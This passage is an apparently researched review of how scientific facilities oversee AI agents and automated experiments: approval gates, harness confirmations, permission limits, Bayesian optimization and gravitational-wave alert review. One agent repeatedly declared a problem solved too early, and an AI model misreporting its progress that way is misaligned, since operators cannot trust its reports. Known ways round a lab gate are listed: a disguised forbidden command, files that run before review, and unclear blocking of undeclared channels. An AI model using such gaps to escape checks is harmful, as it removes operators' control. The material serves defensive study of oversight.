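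Wang and colleagues attacked a copy of the gate on control hardware at the University of Maryland, using 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of its internal workings. The gate rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including values that built up over loops. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts. If those scripts were independent and typical of normal work, the true rate of wrong rejections would be below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. In the cost rule, the automatic part of the gate therefore has a very small f, and it takes none of an operator's time.

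The attacks also exposed ways to bypass the checks. A programmer can disguise a forbidden command so that the first check misses it, and the simulator does not reproduce every feature of the hardware. One method of examining submitted files can run them before any review. It is also unclear whether the gate blocks calls to undeclared equipment. According to the design description, it blocks a call to a device that the operator has not configured and refers it to a person, but the test results list undeclared channels among those that pass. A laboratory that copies the design should test this case itself.

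The simulator cannot fully check a program that acts differently depending on whether an ion is measured as dark or bright. It returns a dark ion with a count of zero for every measurement, so it follows only one branch of the program. The gate rejects such programs when it detects them. This restriction did not affect the calibrations in the study, which fixed all their operations in advance, but it would matter for an experiment that has to adapt within microseconds.

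The gate also does not check whether an experiment makes sense. A program can respect every limit and still measure nothing useful. While the agent was cancelling the magnetic noise, it repeatedly declared the problem solved too early, and an operator had to redirect it. The same model usually answered correctly when the researchers later asked it the underlying questions separately. The operator therefore still had to supervise the science, which the approval tokens did not cover.

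### Confirmation outside the model

Deciding where to put the approval step is more complicated at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), because many agents share many tools. The software that runs a model's tools and applies constraints is known as the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the layer that coordinates an agent's memory, skills and connections. Du and colleagues recommend that the harness require the operator's approval before any action that changes an instrument, may affect data on the host computers or cannot be undone.

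They treat the agent as a fallible operator and do not want the model itself to enforce this, because it may misread or misapply an instruction such as "always ask before moving the stage." They also advise against building a separate confirmation into every tool, because the prompts would then differ from tool to tool and the operator, who is working at the harness, might not see them.

BAIT MCP is a tool server for APS beamlines, a program that offers tools to an agent. It passes the agent's requests to the Bluesky Queue Server, which runs only one measurement procedure or device write at a time. The Queue Server therefore rejects an agent's attempt to move a device during a scan. It can't detect commands that reach the hardware by another route, including when an operator moves a motor by hand. By design, BAIT MCP has no human approval step of its own. Du and colleagues say that a harness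 without a confirmation step would move hardware through it without any review.

The laboratory gate at Duke sits between the agent and the hardware, so it blocks any call without a token, even if a developer connects the wrong harness. The APS arrangement gives operators one consistent place to respond to approval prompts, but it offers no protection against that mistake. Du and colleagues' proposals for a facility-wide system would partly close this gap. The harness would show the prompt, and the service that executes the command would check the caller's permissions and the conditions of the approval.

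Restricting what an agent can reach also reduces the need for approval prompts. APEXA, an APS assistant for analysing X-ray diffraction data, divides 60 tools among five specialist agents, and the agent that moves motors has no tools for deleting or overwriting files. Du and colleagues also suggest a dedicated EPICS gateway that would let agents read a chosen set of process variables and write only to those a workflow needs. Changing the agent's code would not remove that restriction.

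The APS uses Osprey on the accelerator itself, mostly to read and analyse data. Where the agent may also send commands, software checks each one against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel, and the APS currently confines such actions to well-defined measurements. There is no queue to resolve conflicts when two agents try to adjust the same part of the accelerator. Du and colleagues say this has not been a practical problem while commands are so restricted, but will need a solution as agents gain more freedom.

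Du and colleagues draw on working systems, but their rules for approval are recommendations. They report that they have repeatedly swapped models and harnesses without changing the instrument-control code, which supports keeping that code separate from the rest. They do not report how often operators approved or refused an action, or whether the confirmations prevented any errors. Their central catalogue of tools does not exist yet.

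### Approval on shared computers

An AI agent at a research computing centre is less likely to cause physical damage, but it can waste a shared allocation or alter a user's files. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for building and running scientific workflows, which are collections of computing jobs that depend on one another. The established programs Pegasus and HTCondor plan and distribute the jobs. An AI agent writes the workflow, submits it and helps repair it when it fails.

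PegasusAI Studio decides when to ask by looking at the kind of action and where it takes effect:

- The agent may read logs, job records and documentation without asking.
- It may also edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking.
- An edit anywhere else in the user's home directory always needs approval. Those folders include the agent's own configuration, so an unapproved edit there could change the permissions that restrain it.
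- Submitting a workflow always needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

The rules let the agent work freely on a repair but require the user's approval before it uses computing time. The agent may have edited a program many times since the last run, and one approval puts all those edits into effect. The prompt should therefore show the user what has changed, as well as the name of the workflow.

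Thareja and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy. These correspond only approximately to the ten-level scale introduced earlier, because each of the three covers several kinds of action.

| Level in PegasusAI Studio | What the agent does | Nearest levels of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies | 2–4 |
| Approve (the default) | Applies changes and runs commands, but asks before submissions and state-changing actions outside the workflow and data folders | 5 for actions that need approval, about 7 for the rest |
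| Autopilot | Acts without confirmation | 7 or higher |

The developers have not moved any of the protected actions to autopilot. They say that automating even a limited action, such as resubmitting a repaired workflow, would require evidence that the agent can do it reliably without correction. The system records whether a rerun succeeds after the agent helps with a failure, and asks the user whether the suggestion worked. The developers had no feedback data to evaluate when they wrote the paper.

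In one case, a user was reconstructing the Event Horizon Telescope's image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 when two runs failed because three of the four required software packages were missing. The agent found the cause in the job records and rebuilt the packages with the user's approval, fixing three further problems as it did so. The next run completed all 55 jobs in under nine minutes, finishing less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two prompts. Requiring approval evidently did not prevent a quick repair, but it is unclear from this case whether the user would have noticed a bad one.

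PegasusAI Studio also runs some checks before asking anyone for approval. If a workflow expects all computers to share a file system and the chosen ones do not, the system stops the submission and identifies the setting at fault. A simple program can catch that mismatch every time, whereas a user might easily overlook it in a prompt.

The evidence comes from a few case studies that the developers selected. Most users so far are the developers and collaborators who already know Pegasus. The version for campus clusters has run only on a three-node test system with three test users. Thareja and colleagues do not claim that the system saves effort, and they do not count rejected actions.

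### What the person approves

Commercial agents usually ask for approval one command at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems that request approval while running, and most of them ask about every terminal command or every call to an outside service. Facilities have reasons to group more actions into each approval. At the ALS, approving each gap setting separately would have meant about 60 prompts per device. Such frequent prompts tend to tire reviewers, and no single prompt would have shown the range of the scan.

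A larger unit of approval shows the purpose and extent of the work better but leaves more of the detail for later. *Lightfall* (2026) describes control software for X-ray beamlines and an experiment in which the software chooses its own measurement points. The agent set a range of 0 to 5 for each of two axes and started the scan with ten initial points. A person approving such a scan can approve only the range and the method, because the software has not yet chosen most of the points.

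| Unit of approval | Example | What the person can check | What the person may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | A scan command drafted for a beamline user | The exact device and value | The combined effect of many commands |
| Script | A scan of insertion-device gaps at the ALS | The range, the order of steps and the device names | Errors in long or unfamiliar code |
| Plan | The ALS plan before any tool runs | The purpose and the sequence | Values and code that do not exist yet |
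| Job submission | A workflow in PegasusAI Studio | The use of computing time | Edits made since the last run |
| Range for an adaptive scan | Two axes bounded in advance in Lightfall | The outer limits | The individual points |

For a one-off change to an accelerator, the best arrangement is probably the one at the ALS, where the operator approves a plan first and then the finished script. The plan lets the operator catch a misunderstood request before the agent spends time on it, and the script shows what will happen to the hardware. For a routine measurement that staff have already tested, approving the script line by line again would add little, and approving the settings would be enough.

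### What the approver sees

A short, plain-language description of a proposed action is quick to read, but if the action is wrong, the model that made the error may also have written the description. An approver needs evidence that does not depend on that model. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for a detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The assistant would show the operator a justification for a command and a preview of its low-level operations. After the operator confirms, separate software would check the equipment's state and block the command if, for instance, the beam were in an unexpected condition. The initial pilot cannot act, so this part of the design is still untested.

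For the ALS scan, a useful preview should show the range of gaps and the archive dates behind it, the name and present gap of each insertion device, the number of moves and the expected duration. It should also show each device's final position. The request moved each device to its smallest gap and back to its largest, so a script that followed it literally would leave every device at its largest gap, wherever it had started. An operator might well miss this in the code, but would probably notice it in a table of starting and final positions.

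The simulator at Duke already produces most of the information needed for such a preview, because it lists every operation before the program runs. Wang and colleagues use the list for automatic checks. Showing the operator a summary would also help with cases that software cannot settle, if the simulator covers the instrument.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* distinguishes approval gates that only let the user accept or refuse an action from those that also let the user edit it. Editing is convenient when the agent has the right procedure but one wrong value. The software should then check the edited version again, because people also make mistakes and the original checks covered a different command.

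### Whether approval covers later changes

An approval can go out of date if either the action or the machine changes. The Duke gate covers only changes to the action. It recognizes a stored program by a fingerprint calculated from its exact contents, so changing even one character requires a new review. An identical program can skip the simulation and receive a new token immediately.

If an operator later tightens a limit, the software does not detect the change, so the stored approval remains valid until the operator cancels it by hand. Wang and colleagues accepted this weakness because simulating every stored program again after each adjustment would take too long. A facility with several shifts could reasonably choose to repeat the simulations anyway, since the person who tightens a limit may not know which programs earlier shifts approved. Human approvals at Duke can also cover a set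 number of repetitions and last from one session to the next, though an operator can revoke them at any time.

Du and colleagues recommend linking each approval to a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which it is valid, then checking all three again just before execution. An agent's memory that someone once approved a similar action should not count as authorization. Suppose an operator agrees to raise a magnet's current from 100 to 102 amperes. Before the command runs, a colleague lowers the current to 98. The command would still set the current to 102, but the step is now twice as large as the one the operator approved. A gate that compares only the text of the command would allow it, while one that also checks the starting value would require a new approval.

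Automatic recovery raises a similar problem. The Accelerator Assistant can retry a failed step a limited number of times and write a new plan if something unexpected happens. Hellert and colleagues do not say whether a revised plan goes back to the operator. The ALS rule on writes should still stop any new script that changes a setting, but a facility that relied only on plan approval would need to require approval for every revision too.

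### Who may approve

In PegasusAI Studio, the person who approves a submission is normally the one whose allocation it will use. The agent runs under the user's own account, so it has no privileges that the user lacks, and the scheduler records its jobs as the user's. This works because the person who gives permission bears most of the consequences.

At a light source, any harm from an agent's action often falls on people other than the user who requested it. Du and colleagues expect that beamline users may one day adjust some accelerator settings through an agent, for example by slightly shifting the beam's path near their own beamline. A user may be the best judge of whether the shift helps the experiment, but cannot judge its effect on everyone else. At the APS, the crew chief already has authority over accelerator operations during a shift, and an agent's request should go through the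 same person. In Lightfall, the operator answers yes or no in the chat where they are already working. This is convenient, but a facility that uses this method has to make sure the person in the chat has the authority to answer. Under the ALICE-FIT proposal, people's roles would determine which commands they can see or trigger.

The person who made a request is well placed to notice that the agent has misunderstood it, but less likely to notice a mistake in the request itself. In the ALS example, the operator who wrote the prompt also seems to have approved the plan. That is reasonable when an expert is taking a measurement. A second person should probably also approve an unusual change that could interrupt every beamline, even though a night shift may have to wait for someone to become available.

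Some code deserves review well before a shift begins. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) recommends treating everything a language model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing. It also recommends putting all generated code under version control, which records every change, and including it in peer review. Du and colleagues likewise want an extra level of review for reusable procedures that move motors or otherwise change an instrument. Reviewers can then examine the code without holding up the beam, and the operator on shift only has to decide whether the tested procedure and its settings suit the machine at that moment.

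## Setting goals and limits for experiments that run themselves

An operator can approve each action when the actions are few and large. But an X-ray map of a sample can take hundreds of exposures, each chosen in light of the earlier ones, which is too many to approve one at a time. For experiments like this, people can set a goal, a list of allowed actions and a stopping rule in advance, and let the software choose measurements within those limits. People are then "on the loop", meaning they can change the goal or the limits while the experiment runs.

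The goal has to be a number that software can calculate after each measurement, such as the height of a peak. Limits on actions usually include a range for each setting and a list of permitted measurements. Du and colleagues would also limit how fast an agent may send commands, and would have the tools, not the agent, enforce every physical limit. They recommend giving the agent one tool that takes an image at a stated position, because an agent with separate controls for the motors, shutter and detector behaves less predictably. The stopping rule can be a number of measurements, an amount of beam time, or a point at which further measurements are unlikely to improve the result.

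### How the software chooses a measurement

Many self-running experiments use Bayesian optimization, which repeats a short cycle:

1. The instrument takes a few starting measurements, and software reduces each one to a score.
2. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the score at every untried setting and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
3. A rule called the acquisition function ranks the untried settings. It typically favours those with a high predicted score, a high uncertainty or both.
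4. The instrument measures the top-ranked setting, and the new score updates the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the run meets the stopping rule.

In a hypothetical example, a scientist wants to find the temperature that converts the most of a thin film into a particular crystal phase (arrangement of atoms). The software is allowed to test temperatures from 500 to 900 °C in steps of 100 °C, and each test's score is the fraction of the film in the desired phase. The test at 500 °C scores 0.30, and the test at 700 °C scores 0.60.

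Before it has any data, the model predicts 0.40 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.30. It assumes that scores at temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/20,000), which is 0.61 for a gap of 100 degrees and 0.14 for a gap of 200. It also assumes that measurements have no error. The acquisition function adds one standard deviation to the prediction. The table shows that sum for each untried temperature at three points in the run.

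| Temperature | After two tests | After testing 800 °C | After changing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 °C | 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63 | 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56 | 0.56 + 0.16 = 0.72 |
| 800 °C | 0.53 + 0.24 = 0.77 | Already tested | Already tested |
| 900 °C | 0.43 + 0.30 = 0.73 | 0.57 + 0.22 = 0.79 | 0.15 + 0.22 = 0.37 |

The software tests 800 °C, which scores 0.70, and chooses 900 °C next. But the scientist sees in a photograph that half of the film peeled off at 800 °C, and the score doesn't account for peeling.

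One response is to lower the maximum temperature to 700 °C, which leaves 600 °C as the only untried setting. Another is to subtract the fraction of the film that peeled from the objective. The result at 800 °C then falls to 0.20, and after the model recalculates its predictions, 600 °C ranks well above 900 °C.

The software tests 600 °C next in both cases. The new range takes effect immediately and applies regardless of what the model predicts, but the ruined film is still recorded as the best result. The new score corrects that record, though it requires someone to measure the peeling after every test.

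### Changing the goal in a real experiment

*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes SARA-H, a system developed at Cornell University. SARA-H heats stripes of a thin film with a laser, identifies the resulting crystal phases by X-ray diffraction at a synchrotron, and chooses the conditions for the next stripe. In each cycle, it tries to produce as much as possible of one phase from a list, then moves on to the next. People can add phases to the list or remove them during the run.

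In an experiment on oxides of bismuth and titanium, the list began with 12 candidate phases. After 45 cycles, the scientists inspected the maps and removed phases that this heating method seemed unable to produce. They ran 25 more cycles with the shorter list, then kept only three phases for the last 50. Each phase was the target about four times in the first stage, and each of the final three about 17 times in the last. The scientists redirected most of the effort by shortening the list, without choosing individual stripes.

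Chang and colleagues also simulated 500 runs for each of several strategies. Pursuing a single phase throughout found the best conditions for that phase fastest. Cycling through all 12 phases was at first less efficient than measuring wherever the model was most uncertain, but usually overtook that strategy after several cycles. Chang and colleagues expect a list that people have shortened to perform between the single-phase and 12-phase strategies, but they did not test this. The simulations also leave out cases where someone removes a phase that the method could have made.

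A change of goal may not take effect immediately. In the three sessions at the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II) described earlier, the scientist requested 23 changes to how the experiment ran, such as a new objective or search region. Luthra and colleagues report a median of 22 minutes between a request and the first measurement under the new arrangement. Steering by the orientation of two coexisting crystal structures took 47 minutes to set up. They say modifications at this beamline used to take a few hours each. Even so, an instrument that took a measurement every ten seconds would collect about 130 under the old goal in 22 minutes, so it may be better to pause the run first.

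### Adjudicators and queues at two beamlines

*A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (Corrao, Maffettone and colleagues, 2025) describes how NSLS-II separates proposing a measurement from carrying it out. The agents are programs with narrow tasks, such as grouping similar data or fitting a model, and need not include a language model. Passive agents analyse data and report the results, while active agents can also request measurements.

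Each request goes to an adjudicator, a human-controlled program that determines which requests to pass on. Scientists can use it to examine the agents' choices, add their own plans and change what each agent may do. The adjudicator turns accepted requests into measurement plans and sends them to a queue server, which accepts only the types of measurement that people have defined. Safety interlocks, which the agents cannot reach, can still stop a plan from running. Users can monitor, modify or disable the agents at any stage.

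The team tested the framework on two beamlines with very different speeds. One measures X-ray diffraction, which reveals crystal structure, in about ten seconds per point. The other measures X-ray absorption, which reveals the surroundings of particular elements, in about ten minutes per point. A full map of a wafer 60 mm across would take about two days on the first beamline and four months on the second. The team made two nearly identical wafers of aluminium, nickel and platinum, and mounted one at each beamline.

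Suggestions from the agent that analysed the diffraction data went to both beamlines, and the adjudicators removed duplicates. The agent that analysed the absorption data could report what it would measure next but could not add anything to the queue. People had given these two similar agents different permissions, and could change them without rewriting either agent.

The live run also showed a limit of these controls. The agents took many measurements close together near the edge of the wafer and too few in areas they had barely explored. Each measurement was permissible, so the problem could be seen only in the pattern across the wafer and not by checking requests one at a time. The team also collected a conventional grid during the same beam time.

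Corrao and colleagues later compared strategies on a digital twin, a simulation of the experiment, using an artificial wafer with 16,084 points. Each strategy began with the same 49 points and ran ten times. They measured a map's accuracy by its agreement with the map that the same kind of model produces from every point. After measuring 5% of the wafer (about 800 points), the AI-driven strategy produced maps that were 98.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% for random sampling and 95.9% for a grid that became steadily finer.

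The simulation was easier than the real experiment because the software received the correct phase labels instead of inferring them from the data. The software also drew points at random from a distribution that favoured informative places, which helps prevent the crowding seen in the live run. No scientist steered any of the simulated runs, so the comparison supports adaptive measurement but does not show how much a person adds. Corrao and colleagues consider full autonomy appropriate only for well-understood systems, and otherwise recommend that people share control or use the AI only for advice.

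### Autonomous and human-directed runs compared

Neither the live run at NSLS-II nor the SARA-H experiment had a matching run without human steering. The clearest figures come from a chemistry test outside scientific facilities, which compared an optimizer with people who chose every experiment themselves. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) summarizes the test, in which Shields and colleagues asked 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimizer to find the highest-yield conditions for a reaction with ten adjustable parameters, using existing experimental data. The optimizer ran 50 times, for 100 steps each time.

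Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were on average 15% higher than the optimizer's, but by the 15th experiment the optimizer had overtaken them. The chemists presumably knew which conditions were worth trying first. The optimizer had to learn this from results, but it then probably made better use of them than the chemists did.

This is a reason for people to guide the start of a run and hand over later. *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (2026) proposes that a person guide the early exploration and that the system become fully autonomous once the person has confirmed what it should look for. The chemistry test supports only part of the argument. Everyone in it was maximizing yield, so it measured how well people and software pursue a fixed goal and did not test how well people notice that a goal is wrong.

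A person can also add knowledge without choosing any measurements. *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping* (Adams et al., 2023) describes a method that lets a user mark regions of interest, likely phases and likely boundaries at any time, and state how certain each one is. The software combines these marks with the data by treating them as prior probabilities. Adams and colleagues report significantly better maps when the input is appropriate. When the input is wrong, the software needs more data to overcome it if the user marked it as highly certain.

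### Safety boundaries for autonomous laboratories

A poor choice of measurement at a beamline mostly wastes time, but a poor choice of experiment can start a fire in a laboratory where robots mix chemicals. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes safety boundaries for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Its premise is that a model can write a command that is valid code but dangerous when a robot executes it.

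The outermost boundary is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the laboratory may run without direct human control. The framework describes the laboratory's state, x, by its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of materials. Each requirement is written as a function cᵢ(x) that must not exceed zero. For a reactor with a limit of 200 °C, the function is its temperature minus 200. Other functions can represent requirements to keep incompatible chemicals apart or a robot arm out of part of the room.

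A control barrier function keeps the system inside that boundary as conditions change. It is a quantity h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller must keep its rate of change at or above −γh, where γ is a constant that people choose. In the reactor, h can be 200 minus the temperature in °C. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by at most 5 °C per minute at 150 °C, but only 1 °C per minute at 190 °C. If the AI requests 4 °C per minute, the controller allows it at 150 °C and reduces it to 1 °C per minute at 190 °C. The controller makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, so safe commands go through unchanged.

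This works only if the controls have enough influence over the hazard. Reducing the power to a heater will not stop a reaction that already produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a protocol that checks each operation before it begins:

- The AI requests a change, and the software records the reasons for it.
- The software reserves the equipment and records its current state.
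- A digital twin simulates the whole operation, including intermediate states.
- The software tests the simulated results against the limits.
- If they pass, the equipment carries out the operation, and sensors can trigger an abort if its behaviour departs from the prediction.
- The software confirms the final state and releases the equipment.

In the paper's example, the AI plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan. The AI then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this plan passes.

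*Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst case as a successful intervention in a working system, but it reports no experiments of its own and leaves deployment results to later versions. It relies partly on tests in which language models often failed to recognize laboratory hazards. Those tests are evidence that models need external safeguards, but they do not measure how well the safeguards work. The Duke gate from the previous section offers some experimental support for simulating a program and checking it against limits, but only for lasers, voltages and pulses, which are much easier to simulate than an unfamiliar reaction. Nobody appears to have tested the full combination of safeguards in *Safe-SDL*.

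The framework would also let a laboratory system that people watch continuously earn permission to work alone within strict limits, typically after hundreds of successful operations. The system would lose that permission automatically after a safety incident. Hundreds of operations may be too few for severe hazards, because even 300 statistically independent operations without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the incident rate is below about 1%.

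### What people contribute during a run

*Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that work in scientific teams and classifies human input as evaluative, guidance or corrective. The definitions in the table come from that paper, and the examples apply them to experiments at facilities.

| Type of input | What the person provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative (a rating) | A judgement of the quality of a result | A scientist says that the early exploration is good enough to hand over control |
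| Guidance | An instruction, demonstration or critique | A scientist shortens the list of phases or marks a likely boundary |
| Corrective | A direct edit or repair | A scientist changes the label on a misidentified diffraction pattern |

They also distinguish coarse input, which covers a whole result, from fine input on a particular step, and record whether the input arrives before, during or after the task. In their representative set of 19 systems, evaluative input is the main type in 11, guidance in five and correction in three. Seven of the 19 receive their main input only after the task. Most of these systems do research on computers, where a team can discard a bad result and start again. A facility has more reason to ask for input during the run, since feedback after the run cannot recover lost beam time or a damaged sample.

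The type of input affects how much the software can learn from it. A low rating for a map does not show whether the fault lies in the sample, the score or the search range. Guidance can redirect the search, but if the score comes from a faulty analysis, someone also has to correct the analysis.

An agent may not ask for help when it needs it. Emami and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, ten research tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. When they encouraged it to use the tool, it asked only one question across all ten tasks. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions, 71% of them requests for an evaluation and 4% requests for a correction. Its average score was then 0.24, down from 0.39 without the tool. The replies were automatic prompts to continue, so the drop does not show that human advice is unhelpful. Newer models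 may be better at judging when to ask.

Separate software should decide when to call a person until a facility has tested its own agent's ability to do so. The software could call someone when the best result lies at the edge of the allowed range, for example, or when measurements cluster in one area. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Miller, Divan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI advisor that monitors an experiment's progress and helps people adapt it. In 64 trials, the system improved a key measure of a conducting polymer's performance by 150% over the usual method of making the films. Because the comparison was with another manufacturing method, the advisor's share of that gain is unknown.

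### When the objective is wrong

An experiment can stay within the limits on its actions and still fail because its goal was badly chosen. *Human-AI collaborative autonomous synthesis with pulsed laser deposition for remote epitaxy* (2025) describes one that nearly did. The team used laser pulses to deposit barium titanate on a one-atom-thick layer of graphene, and software chose the growth conditions for 37 films in six batches. A formula converted each film's Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light that shows the state of the graphene, into a single score.

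After each batch, the scientists met to review the results with the AI. At the first meeting, they found that an early outlier had badly distorted the model, and they began refining how the software fitted the spectra. According to the paper, the experiment as first set up would have failed without these meetings. The team did not test this, but it is plausible because a false score early in a run can misdirect many later measurements.

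The paper also reports that the software found good conditions faster than 500 simulated random searches. That comparison assumed the final model was correct, so it shows the search was efficient according to the model but cannot show that the score measured the right thing.

Even how researchers simplify the data can change the goal. Corrao and colleagues divided their simulated wafer into regions in three ways. They grouped points with the exact same combination of phases, points with similar proportions of phases, and points with similar diffraction patterns. The three maps differed greatly, and software searching for boundaries would have measured different places on each.

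The measurement may also be unable to distinguish success from failure. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made both the intended compound and an unwanted one with the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish them, so the system continued with the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The laboratory then added nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure. The dispute over new materials claimed by the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, is also about whether materials were misidentified.

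Someone therefore has to look at intermediate results, and at more than a graph of the rising score. In one session at NSLS-II, the scientist noticed that measurements had drifted towards one crystal structure when the aim was to study another, and the agents then found and corrected a bias in how the software chose points. A useful check would include the following:

- **The raw data behind the best and worst scores**, in case an outlier or a failed fit produced them.
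- **A map of where the system has measured**, to reveal crowding and neglected areas.
- **A second kind of measurement on a few samples**, to test whether the score reflects what the scientist wants.
- **Some points chosen by a grid or at random**, because a model with a bad objective may never request the measurements that would expose the problem.

The timing of these checks should depend on how much the system can use up between them. An hourly check comes after about 360 diffraction measurements at ten seconds each, but after only six absorption measurements at ten minutes each. The barium titanate team met after about every six films. Scientists should make the first check early, because the model has few results then and a single bad one can redirect the whole search. If they find a serious problem, they can pause the run at the next safe point and keep the emergency stop for immediate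 danger.

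## Checking data and alerts before they are released

Before releasing data, a facility has to decide whether other people can rely on them, because mistakes can spread into work that the facility does not control. Gravitational-wave observatories have handled this decision in three ways since 2016. At first, people checked every candidate before astronomers heard about it. Later, software sent alerts immediately, and people then confirmed or withdrew them. More recently, automated tests have also determined which candidates need a person's immediate attention.

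### What can be wrong with an alert

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, and the strongest known sources are pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. The two LIGO detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, and the Virgo detector near Pisa measure the waves with lasers. Search programs scan the data for signals and estimate how often noise alone would produce something as convincing. A merger of neutron stars can also give off light that fades within days, so the LIGO and Virgo collaborations alert astronomers, who search the part of the sky where the signal seems to have come from with telescopes.

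The main difficulty is glitches, short bursts of noise from the instrument or its surroundings. A glitch can look like a merger and cause a false alert, or overlap a real signal and distort the estimate of where the signal came from. *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events* (Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a detector typically had about one noticeable glitch a minute in the third observing run, from April 2019 to March 2020. Analysts use about eight seconds of data for a typical black-hole merger, so the chance of a glitch in that window was 12% for one detector and 32% for three. In practice, 18 of the 74 events in the catalogues from that run had data quality problems.

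A reviewer has to judge both whether a candidate is real and whether its published details are sound. A false candidate needs a retraction, while a real one with a glitch needs only a warning or a corrected map.

### People check every candidate first

In the second observing run, from November 2016 to August 2017, people had to approve every alert before it went out. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy*. Software marked promising candidates and sent requests for sign-off. Operators at each site had to check within a minute that the detector was in its normal state and that nothing unusual, such as a thunderstorm or a passing truck, had disturbed it. Experts on the instruments, the calibration and the search programs then met by phone or online to study the candidate. If the candidate passed, an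 advocate for the astronomers chose the best available sky map and released the alert to partner observatories.

The reviewers rejected about half of the candidates because of glitches. They approved 14 alerts, and later analysis confirmed six as real. The collaborations retracted one of the other eight after linking it to seismic noise, and dropped the remaining seven because they were consistent with noise or did not reappear in the later analysis.

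Eight of the 14 alerts went unconfirmed despite careful checking, but the reviewers could not have prevented all eight. The search programs had estimated that noise would produce candidates like these between 2.7 and six times a year. Ordinary noise in two detectors can line up by chance without leaving a visible glitch, and checking the instruments more closely does not catch such cases.

Review also took time. Eight of the alerts went out within an hour of the event, and the median delay was 40 minutes. The longest delays also had other causes. One alert took more than 16 hours because of the work needed to produce its sky map. Another took nearly 14 hours, almost 11 of them before the candidate entered the database.

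The experts also recovered events that the automatic procedures would have lost. One real signal arrived in January 2017, when the calibration was not in its normal state, and another in June, while staff at Hanford were doing routine maintenance on the detector's alignment. Abbott and colleagues credit both recoveries to "expert vigilance rather than automated procedures."

The automatic checks nearly rejected the most important signal of the run. On 17 August 2017, the detectors recorded the first known merger of two neutron stars, and less than two seconds later space telescopes saw a burst of gamma rays. A loud glitch at Livingston had caused the software to reject the signal there, and the signal in Virgo was too weak to detect, so the search program reported a candidate from Hanford alone. The first alert went out after 27 minutes with a map that covered the whole sky. Analysts then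 removed the glitch from the Livingston data and sent a much better map about five hours after the event.

### Alerts go out first, and people confirm or retract them

In the third run, the collaborations made alerts public and stopped waiting for human approval before sending them. Software checked only a few basic conditions, such as whether the detectors were in observing mode and whether staff were injecting a test signal. A rapid response team of experts then examined each significant candidate and confirmed or retracted it. The team's median response time was 35 minutes.

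The collaborations retracted 24 of the 80 public alerts, or 30%. In one case, two noise-removal programs at Virgo began to interfere with each other. The noise rose steadily, and a search program reported repeated false candidates until one passed the threshold for an alert. People quickly withdrew that alert. Another retraction took about 80 minutes, partly because of a fault in the connection to the network that distributes alerts. Staff who rely on retraction therefore need a retraction channel as dependable as the alert channel.

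Some causes took much longer to find. In November 2019, a candidate at Hanford turned out to match noise from a device that moves one of the detector's small mirrors. According to Davis and colleagues, the investigation took several days.

### Software chooses which candidates need a person

The rapid response team worked from a Data Quality Report, a set of automated tests that starts when a search program reports a promising candidate. Developers introduced these reports for the third run and rebuilt much of the software for the fourth, which lasted from May 2023 to November 2025. *LIGO Detector Characterization* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) explains how the collaborations used the reports in the later parts of that run.

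Each test examines the data around the candidate, and many return one of three labels: pass, data quality issue or task error. Within about five minutes, these labels determine whether the rapid response team examines the candidate. The team does so if any test finds an issue or fails to run properly. Otherwise, the candidate needs no further human review at that stage. Calling the team when a test doesn't run properly is a sensible precaution, because a software fault could otherwise look like a clean result.

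The five-minute target is based on astronomers' needs. Davis and colleagues say that results this early can support a decision within ten minutes of detection. They also set targets of an hour, roughly the time many wide-field telescopes need to begin observing, and a day, because the light from a neutron-star merger can fade quickly after one or two days. A few candidates can be settled only with the slower tests.

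Most of the tests report a p-value, the probability that ordinary data would produce a result at least as unusual as the one observed. A low p-value raises a flag. The table describes the main tests and shows how many of the human-identified problems each one found in data from the third run.

| Test | What it compares | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Glitchfind | The power left after subtracting the best-fitting merger signal, against steady random noise | 83% |
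| Stationarity | The noise in a short stretch, often 8 seconds, against a longer one, often 512 seconds | 48% |
| GSpyNetTree | An image of the data, against known types of glitch, using neural networks | 37%, with no false alarms |
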